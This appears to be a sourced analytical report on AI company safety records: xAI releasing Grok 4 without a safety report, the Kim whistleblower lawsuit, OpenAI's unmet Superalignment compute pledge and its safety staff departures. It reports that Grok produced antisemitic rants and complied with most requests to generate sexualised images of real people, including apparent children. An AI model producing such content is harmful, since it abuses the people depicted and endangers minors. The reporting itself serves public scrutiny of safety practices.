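AI companies often publish a safety report when they release a major model, describing how they tested it for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they added. xAI drew criticism for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. According to Fortune (2025), a company whose testing shows that its model can help users create biological weapons may need to add safeguards before the public gets access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had recently judged that all the major AI companies lacked robust safety strategies.

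xAI may have tested Grok 4 for safety and kept the results private, but without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was safe to release or whether anyone had checked. That August, xAI published a model card for Grok 4, a short document with safety test results. People had already been using the model for weeks, so the card came too late to affect the decision to release it.

xAI did not clearly rule out a repeat in its December framework. It listed benchmark results for major new releases among the things it may share with "relevant audiences", which could mean the public, a regulator or a few customers.

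### Antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Grok produced antisemitic rants in the same month that Grok 4 came out. They followed an instruction to the chatbot to be blunter, according to the headline of The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is'* (2025). Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said the bigger question might be whether users had goaded Grok into the rants or whether biased and flawed instructions had caused them all along. If the instructions were to blame, the company could largely fix the problem by rewriting them.

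Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs, so that the chatbot would not learn to make it. That had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator said that users had often asked Grok to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

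Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble working out which xAI team to contact. X's existing filters were poorly suited to the problem because platforms typically find child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, and a newly generated image has no match. In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account use them.

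On December 28, 2025, Grok made and shared a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. Grok also wrote an apology that circulated afterwards, at a user's request. xAI had made no official statement days later, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). Musk later said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that the company fixed such bugs immediately.

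In the best-known estimate of the scale, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, calculated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Siddiqui and colleagues give these totals without explaining how the group found and classified the images. The overall total depends heavily on whether a picture of an adult in a bikini counts as sexualised. The count of children depends on guesses about age. Children make up less than 1 percent of the images, so misjudging the ages of a small share of the adults could change that count a great deal. If reviewers mistook 1 in 200 of the adults for children, they would add about 15,000 images to the count of children.

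Other estimates are lower. Intelligibberish's headline figure is 6,700 sexualised images an hour. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, puts the total at over a million. The exact total is uncertain because these sources may be counting different periods or kinds of image, but even the lower figures amount to abuse on a huge scale.

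X then said it would block users from making images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such content is illegal, and xAI said it would do the same in the Grok app. Post reporters found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app. In October 2026 Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, said she had produced a sexualised image of herself with Grok within seconds.

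All of this is strong evidence of weak content safety, but only indirect evidence about extinction risk. xAI says it has separate filters for weapons questions, and much of the sexual material resulted from product choices. xAI deliberately released flirtatious AI companions, and Musk was pushing staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok.

The incidents are more worrying as evidence of how xAI makes decisions. Managers heard repeated warnings and released the tools anyway, and employees who saw a danger didn't know whom to tell. The same habits would be much more dangerous if the warnings were about a model that could help spread a pathogen, because xAI could not undo the harm by changing a setting.

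### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. He claims he was fired for raising safety concerns and is seeking unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. The following account is his side of the case, as reported in *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

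Kim says he joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a key leadership position within months. He repeatedly complained that the company's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed that it would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Kim, Musk expected xAI to do proper safety testing, but Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's directives and refused to put safety mechanisms in place. Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief company leaders on AI safety.

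Kim also alleges that Ba dismissed his concerns with the words "AI will kill us all anyway". If Ba said this and meant it, the person in charge of safety at xAI thought catastrophe was certain and took that as a reason to do less.

Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, and Ba did not immediately reply to Bloomberg. xAI's first real opportunity to answer in public was a New York City Council hearing on October 5. The company responded to a subpoena with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city, and did not attend (CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*). It sent Castillo Madrid to a second hearing on October 16, after the council threatened further legal action.

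Kim testified that day that he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he also said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that he told the council xAI considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable.

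Castillo Madrid presented the company as focused on safety. She said under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations, so she neither confirmed nor denied his claims. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid had lied. A government affairs manager might not have heard about one engineer's dismissal a year earlier, but it seems less likely that she prepared for the hearing without learning of a lawsuit that Reuters and Bloomberg had covered four months before.

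If Kim is right about Musk's orders, Musk asked for safety work and a subordinate failed to do it, so xAI's small safety team is weaker evidence that Musk didn't care about catastrophic risk. Kim is suing Musk's companies, so he has no obvious reason to flatter Musk, although it may help his case to show that he was doing what Musk wanted. His account is also plausible because Ba ran both research and safety, and any engineer Ba assigned to safety couldn't work on making Grok more capable.

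But Musk shares the responsibility with Ba. He was constantly at xAI's offices from May 2025, sometimes sleeping there, and he closely tracked how long users spent talking to Grok. Given how involved he was, he could have found out that the safety team had only two or three people, and he had the power to enlarge it.

Kim's account also seems to conflict with the claim by The Verge's second source that Musk himself saw safety as censorship. Both could be true, since Musk may have wanted Grok tested for weapons risks while disliking limits on what it could say or draw. If the case goes to trial, messages between Musk and Ba could show whether Musk ordered the testing and whether he checked that it had happened.

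## Did OpenAI deliver the fifth of its computing power it promised?

OpenAI almost certainly didn't give the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. People who worked on the team or closely with it put the figure at 1 to 2 percent. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it pledged a fixed amount of compute over four years without a schedule, and the four years don't end until mid-2027.

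### What OpenAI promised

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had in July 2023, excluding any chips it bought or rented afterwards. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, described the pledge the same way later that month in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), citing "20% of the compute secured so far" and a deadline of mid-2027.

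Other people understood the promise to be bigger. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said in introducing his interview with Leike that OpenAI would give the project 20 percent of its computational resources. He called this a huge amount and said the project was probably the best-resourced attempt anywhere to align superintelligent AI. A listener could easily have concluded that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever use.

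Even the exact wording is ambiguous. "Secured" might mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it might include chips it had ordered or contracted for but not yet received. OpenAI also didn't say whether it was promising a fixed amount of computation or the use of machines. Reserving a fifth of its 2023 machines for alignment for four years would give researchers four times as much computation as spreading a fifth of that one year's computation over the same period.

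### How much is a fifth?

A simple example shows how much the reading of the promise matters. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, that it used 100 units in the following year, and that its use then tripled every year. The tripling is only an assumption about OpenAI's growth.

| Year after the pledge | OpenAI's total use | 20 units in all, spread evenly | 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 20 units every year |
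|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) | 20 (6.7%) |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.7%) |

OpenAI would use 4,000 units over the four years. Twenty units in all would be half a percent of that, and 20 units every year would be 2 percent. A fifth of the total would be 800 units, 40 times the smallest amount that could satisfy the pledge. Slower growth would narrow these gaps but not close them. If OpenAI's use only doubled each year, 5 units a year would still fall from 5 percent of its use in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

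The pledge was still generous by 2023 standards. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The New Yorker later estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than $1 billion, which would put the total stock of compute at over $5 billion.

But OpenAI soon planned to spend far more than that. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its later infrastructure commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. A pledge worth $1 billion would be about 0.6 percent of that yearly average. Giving up a fifth of its chips in 2023 would have hurt OpenAI's other projects, but the same value of compute would hardly be missed in 2027.

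### What the team received

Fortune published the first detailed account of the shortfall in May 2024, days after Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra chips for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

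The refusals matter because this team was far below the level of computing power OpenAI had publicly announced. If OpenAI had wanted to move towards 20 percent, it could easily have done so by approving the requests. Refusals alone would prove little, since AI researchers nearly always want more chips and Fortune doesn't report how often OpenAI turned down other teams.

The team did get enough compute for some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

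One source also said OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The team therefore had no yearly target to hold managers to, and managers could turn down a request without admitting they were breaking a promise.

Five of Kahn's sources said that getting compute became harder after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But another source said the team had struggled to get compute from the start.

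Both accounts could be true, since a shortage in July could have worsened in November. But the dissenting source's version is more damaging to OpenAI, because if the team was short of chips from its first months, the company probably never budgeted for the pledge. A feud that nobody foresaw when OpenAI made the pledge could explain a shortage that began only in November.

In April 2026, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute instead of the promised fifth. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, a blog post about the investigation. One researcher added that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

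Old chips make the share harder to interpret. If a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one, a team with two old chips has 2 percent of the company's chips but only 1 percent of its computing power. The team's real share was therefore smaller than the New Yorker's sources said if they were counting chips, but if they were counting computation, their figure already accounts for the difference.

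They may also have been comparing the team's compute with a larger total than the one in the pledge. OpenAI promised a fifth of its July 2023 stock, while "the company's compute" could mean whatever it had at the time. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled by early 2024, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 2 to 4 percent of the 2023 stock. That would still be less than the 5 percent a year that an even schedule requires, but the shortfall would be much smaller than if measured against the full 20 percent.

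### How good is the evidence?

Only about 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI dissolved it, so some may have spoken to both Fortune and The New Yorker, and the two publications may have had fewer than ten witnesses between them. Most of the sources are anonymous, and people whose team had lost a fight over resources might exaggerate how badly the company treated them.

But Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they criticised the company, although Altman said it had never enforced the clause. Leike had also complained publicly, under his own name, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

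OpenAI doesn't seem to have offered its own figure, though it has the records to do so. In the passage thezvi quotes, its denial directly follows a claim that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money, so it may be disputing only that claim. If the team had received 10 or 15 percent, OpenAI could easily have answered two damaging articles by publishing that number.

The finding that the team received far less than 20 percent is more certain than the exact figure of 1 to 2 percent. It is also the finding that matters for judging whether OpenAI's beliefs drove how it allocated computing power, and it would matter even if OpenAI had never made the pledge. OpenAI had just warned of human extinction and set up this team as its main research effort to prevent it, yet managers gave the team a very small share of the scarce chips they divided up each quarter.

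It is less clear whose priorities the share reflects. Fortune's sources say McGrew and Murati took part in the refusals, but don't say whether Altman made or approved the decisions. As chief executive, he could probably have overruled them, and because the pledge was public, he had every reason to check on it. But he may have failed to enforce the promise, which isn't quite the same as deciding to break it.

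### Could OpenAI have planned to deliver later?

A defender of OpenAI could argue that the team's first ten months don't show whether the company kept its promise. OpenAI promised a total over four years, so it could have given alignment 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year without contradicting the announcement.

There are also sensible reasons to provide much of the compute later. A new team needs time to hire people and find experiments worth running at scale. Under OpenAI's research plan, the team would first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and OpenAI would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the system's work. And if OpenAI had counted chips it had contracted for but not yet received, some of the promised compute didn't exist in 2023.

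This explanation doesn't fit well with what people at OpenAI reportedly said and did. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been planning to deliver most of the compute in 2026 or 2027, she could have told him to wait. This is a report of a private conversation, and Murati may have been speaking only for herself, but she helped decide how much compute the team got.

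The team apparently didn't know of such a plan either. A research group due to receive 85% of its compute in the final year would need to know that to choose projects and hire people, but Kahn's source described the team as having to guess.

Waiting would also have undermined the goal of solving the problem within four years. Researchers use the results of one large experiment to plan the next, and a team that gets most of its chips in the last year has time for only a few. OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year. It could still give compute to other people working on superintelligence alignment, since it had said when announcing the team that it expected "many teams to contribute", but the dissolved team would have used most of the late compute.

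OpenAI probably announced a number that sounded serious without deciding who would give up the chips, rather than planning to deliver the compute late. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool", and the announcement was also a job advertisement, urging machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to make the switch. OpenAI got those benefits as soon as it made the promise, but it would have to set aside the compute again in every quarterly budget.

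That explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied in July 2023. Managers may have meant the pledge when they made it and then found, quarter after quarter, that something else seemed more urgent. thezvi makes a stronger claim under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", but an OpenAI co-founder led the team, which did real research and published some of it.

### What became of the pledge

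OpenAI kept the pledge after it dissolved the team, but described it differently. In a US Senate letter dated July 22, 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", and what steps it was taking to do so. If it would not, they asked what percentage safety research was getting.

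The senators had left out the words "secured to date", so they asked about a much larger promise than OpenAI had made. They had also requested the actual percentage only if the company answered no. By answering yes, OpenAI could avoid giving that percentage, which would have shown whether its answer was true.

Jason Kwon, then chief strategy officer, answered on July 31. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's wording kept the original pledge's limit to resources OpenAI had already secured in 2023, but readers unfamiliar with that pledge could easily miss the limit.

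Altman posted his own version the next day, writing that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces the post.

Altman's version differed from OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, which reserved the compute for one problem, the alignment of superintelligence. He was right that the announcement didn't reserve it for one team. But OpenAI had described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation and bias, as separate from the new team's work. Under Altman's version, all of that other work could count towards the 20 percent.

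This change could make the pledge almost meaningless. In the example above, the pledge comes to 20 units in all, and OpenAI uses 900 in the third year alone, so it could meet the whole pledge with 2.2 percent of that year's compute. Checking the conversations of hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users for abuse and training models to refuse harmful requests both take computing power. If that work counts, OpenAI may have met the pledge long ago without doing any extra research on extinction risk.

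Altman's post made the pledge easier to satisfy, but it also made it sound bigger by leaving out that the original covered only compute secured by 2023. If he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing resources, that was far more than the company promised in 2023, and there is no sign that OpenAI has come near it.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an accounting under either version. Its 2026 safety announcements don't provide one either. The 20 percent overhead for monitoring AI agents that year is the extra computing power needed to watch agents while they work, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept a promise about alignment research.

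In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". The statement gives no figure for compute spent on safety.

Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for the silence. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the information was competitively sensitive. Competitors would learn much less from the size of a stock of chips more than three years old.

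OpenAI could account for its promise on one page by stating how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, how much it has used for superintelligence alignment each year since, and which projects it counted. Without those figures, outsiders won't be able to tell in July 2027 whether the company kept its promise, even on the reading most favourable to it.

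## Who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, and what replaced those teams?

More than a dozen people who worked on the long-term dangers of AI left OpenAI in 2024, and the company closed two of the teams that did this work. There is strong evidence that people resigned but little that they were laid off, since OpenAI offered the remaining members other jobs. The company has since created a board committee and a short-lived successor team, and put new leadership in charge of catastrophic-risk testing. There is no current public figure for how many people work on safety at OpenAI.

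### The board crisis and the spring resignations

Superalignment had lost Sutskever, its most powerful member, in the board crisis of November 2023, six months before he resigned. Some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and did not help direct it. Leike therefore had to argue for the team without a co-founder's support while managers were refusing its requests for computing power.

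*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three directors focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also lost their seats on OpenAI's board. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The three were probably Sutskever and the outside directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Researchers who thought managers were neglecting a danger now had fewer sympathetic directors to appeal to.

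Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, said the change of board "sort of sealed the deal". He felt that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been gathering power since then, though he admitted he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes. He had begun to think about leaving before the crisis, so the crisis probably hastened his exit more than caused it.

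William Saunders, a member of Superalignment, left in February 2024, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*. Kokotajlo left in April, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and became a public critic of the company. Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, left the same month. In May, Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had also reportedly fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring for leaking information.

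Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and later founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leike posted only "I resigned" on May 14. Three days later, he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He later joined Anthropic.

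Sutskever's farewell is weak evidence that he was content when he left. He had tried to remove Altman six months earlier, and the exit agreements in force that spring gave him a financial reason to keep any complaints to himself. Leike spoke bluntly despite the same pressure, so his statement is stronger evidence of his views. When US senators asked about non-disparagement agreements in a July 2024 letter, OpenAI pledged not to enforce them, according to BNN Bloomberg.

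OpenAI closed Superalignment within days of the two resignations and told its remaining members, about 25 people, that they would move to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post, which said OpenAI would now put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. Superalignment's task had been to prepare for AI that didn't exist yet, so the change gave its kind of research a lower priority even if every member stayed at OpenAI.

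### How many had gone by August?

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left that year, leaving about 16 of roughly 30 people. Goldman names eight who left after Sutskever and Leike: John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, and the researchers Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman joined Anthropic to concentrate on AI safety, and Bills also moved there.

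Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier, so he was probably relying on memory and on friends who still worked on AGI safety there. His estimate still holds up fairly well. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo himself to Goldman's eight gives 12 names, close to the 14 departures his figures imply. Nobody has published the list he was counting from, so these may not be the same people.

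He was also campaigning against his former employer. That month he and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, saying that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did "not seem in good faith". But a grudge would bias his account of why people left more than his count of how many did. He acknowledged that he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

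A day after the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In Goldman's account, the company neither disputed Kokotajlo's figures nor offered its own.

Kokotajlo was describing a narrow group, and later reports sometimes applied his estimate to a wider one. By October, Fortune (2024) was reporting that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. In May, Fortune (2024) had reported that "many dozens" of employees were still working on AI safety issues, even after Superalignment closed. Superalignment alone had about 25 members at that point, so Kokotajlo's 30 can't have included many people who worked on policy or on the safety of current products. Half of the researchers working on long-term safety may have left while most of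 the company's safety staff stayed.

The departure of 14 people from a group of 30 far exceeded OpenAI's usual turnover. Sherwood News had a data firm check where the 702 employees who signed the November 2023 letter supporting Altman were working. Only 41 of them, about 6 percent, had left by September 2024. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost about two people.

The comparison is imperfect because the data came from public profiles such as LinkedIn, which people update late, and many of the best-known people who left never signed the letter. But even if all of the roughly 68 employees who didn't sign had also left, OpenAI would have lost about 14 percent of its roughly 770 employees at the time, while Kokotajlo's group lost 47 percent.

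OpenAI grew to about 1,700 employees over the same period, which matters as much as the resignations to the share of staff working on safety. Kokotajlo's figure of 16 includes only those who remained from the original 30, so it excludes any replacements OpenAI had hired.

| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the departures | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
| September 2024, if OpenAI replaced nobody | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |
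| September 2024, if OpenAI replaced everyone | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |

The share of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety would have fallen by more than half even if the company had filled every vacancy. To keep the share at 3.9 percent, OpenAI would have needed about 66 people on AGI safety by September.

The departures could weaken the safety of OpenAI's current products even if AGI is far off, because AGI safety researchers had also devised some of the most effective ways to stop existing models from writing malware or giving instructions for biological weapons. How much the departures matter beyond that depends partly on whether AGI is near. Goldman notes that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought AGI was decades away and the focus on threats to humanity was overhyped.

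### AGI Readiness and Rosie Campbell's testimony

In October 2024, OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had been at OpenAI for more than six years. Teams he led had started the company's programme of inviting outsiders to attack its models before release, and had led work on its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

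Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving because he lacked the time and freedom to publish on every topic he thought important, wanted to be independent of the industry, and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy.

Brundage wrote in his post that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders wouldn't find this controversial, and that whether a lab is ready now is a separate question from whether it is on track to be ready in time. He also praised the company's growing investment in safety culture and encouraged people to work there, which doesn't suggest that hostile managers drove him out. Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on research into AGI's risks. Brundage was milder, calling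 some limits on publishing reasonable but saying they had become too much for him.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on his team, gave a more critical account in court on May 7, 2026. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which claims that they abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. She said that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was very focused on research and people often talked about AGI and safety, but that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization" (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026)).

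She also said that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. That supports the view that safety staff lost not only Sutskever but also allies on the board. Kolter, who researches AI security, joined the board in August 2024, which may have made up for some of the loss.

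Campbell's most concrete example was Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model posed no huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's safety procedures had therefore failed at least once before the teams closed, and the incident was one of the warning signs that led the company's board of directors to fire Altman.

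Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that building AGI probably requires significant funding, which gives OpenAI a reason to sell products. She said that commercial products need computing power, but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The two answers are compatible if she thinks OpenAI could benefit humanity without building AGI itself. Campbell, who was Musk's witness in his suit against OpenAI, also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. She had never claimed inside knowledge of xAI.

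She had even signed the letter calling for Altman's return in 2023. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026), she said she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Schulman and Bills signed too, and both left within a year. Signing the letter is therefore weak evidence that an employee trusted Altman on safety.

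Campbell testified under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her. Her account of the shift towards products agrees with Leike's and Kokotajlo's. But all three worked in parts of the company that lost influence, and people in a growing product team might have said that OpenAI learned to make its research useful in those years.

### Did OpenAI cut jobs or move them?

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, it reassigned the Superalignment staff and gave members of AGI Readiness the chance to find other posts. There is no report that it laid off safety researchers in either closure, so "exodus" is accurate for the resignations but misleading if it suggests layoffs.

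A company can lose safety posts without dismissing anyone if researchers resign and it leaves their posts vacant or hires replacements to work on something else. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the vacancies it filled, so it is unknown whether the company lost posts this way.

After OpenAI abolished Campbell's team, she looked for another post at the company but found none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. About half of the team also chose to leave rather than take another job at OpenAI, according to Business Insider. OpenAI's records probably count these departures as resignations, even though the company had already abolished the team.

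Some of the work moved to other teams. Kokotajlo said that some former Superalignment researchers had joined teams where they could pursue similar projects. Brundage's economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest of Brundage's staff joined other teams. He was also handing some projects over to a new team called Mission Alignment.

These transfers make the remaining safety effort hard to measure. A researcher who moves from Superalignment to a general research team may still spend all week on the same problem, or only an afternoon. Either way, the number of dedicated safety staff falls by one. Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI ended 2024 with fewer people in teams devoted to long-term risk than it had at the start, but they can't tell how much the total hours of work fell.

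Some of the safety effort also moved to other companies. Leike, Schulman and Bills went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company whose stated purpose is safety. Safety research overall may therefore have shrunk less than it did at OpenAI, although the departing staff knew OpenAI's models best.

### What OpenAI set up afterwards

OpenAI announced the first new body, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024. Its oversight may matter a great deal, but it replaced little of Superalignment's work because it can't do the experiments that 25 researchers would have done.

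Mission Alignment was closer to a successor team, at least in name. Altman announced it on September 25, 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. Murati, who had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, announced her resignation the same day. Data Phoenix, a technology news site, describes the team's task as explaining OpenAI's mission and the impact of AI to employees and the public, and helping keep the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. That work resembles policy and communication more than research on controlling AI.

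The mission alignment team also had only six or seven members. Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded it and transferred its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how AI will change the world, but had left OpenAI by August. Any projects begun under Brundage that survived had changed hands at least twice in about 16 months.

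Most of OpenAI's visible catastrophic-risk work now falls under preparedness, its term for testing whether models could cause severe harm and planning safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead this work, and Altman said the appointment would let him "sleep better tonight". OpenAI declined to comment when TechCrunch asked about its current approach to AGI alignment, the problem the Superalignment team had worked on.

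Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024, when his predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found a start-up. His departure became public in July 2026, as OpenAI merged safety and research under a single vice president, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026)). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness then.

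Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports more departures at about the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July changes as part of a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. The comparison with 2024 is only partly fair, because several senior people in sales, product and operations left in the same months.

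In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central Preparedness team in July and moved its senior staff into existing teams that would handle cyber and biological threats. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web updated its article to include the denial, and Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) treats the matter as disputed.

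Both accounts may describe much the same arrangement. Three specialists who report to the head of safety could be a Preparedness team with three branches, or the remnants of a central team that the company broke up while keeping the team's name. Staff lists from before and after July would help show which description fits better. OpenAI's statement doesn't include the team's size or Scandinaro's place in it.

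OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a total for its safety staff elsewhere. According to BNN Bloomberg, its 2024 reply to the senators covered computing power and exit agreements but not staff numbers. OpenAI's *Safety* news page has posts up to November 9, 2026, but none of their titles mentions a headcount. The most recent usable figures are Fortune's "many dozens" from May 2024 and Kokotajlo's 16 from August 2024. They measure different groups, and both are more than two years old.

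## Did either company spend more on safety after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

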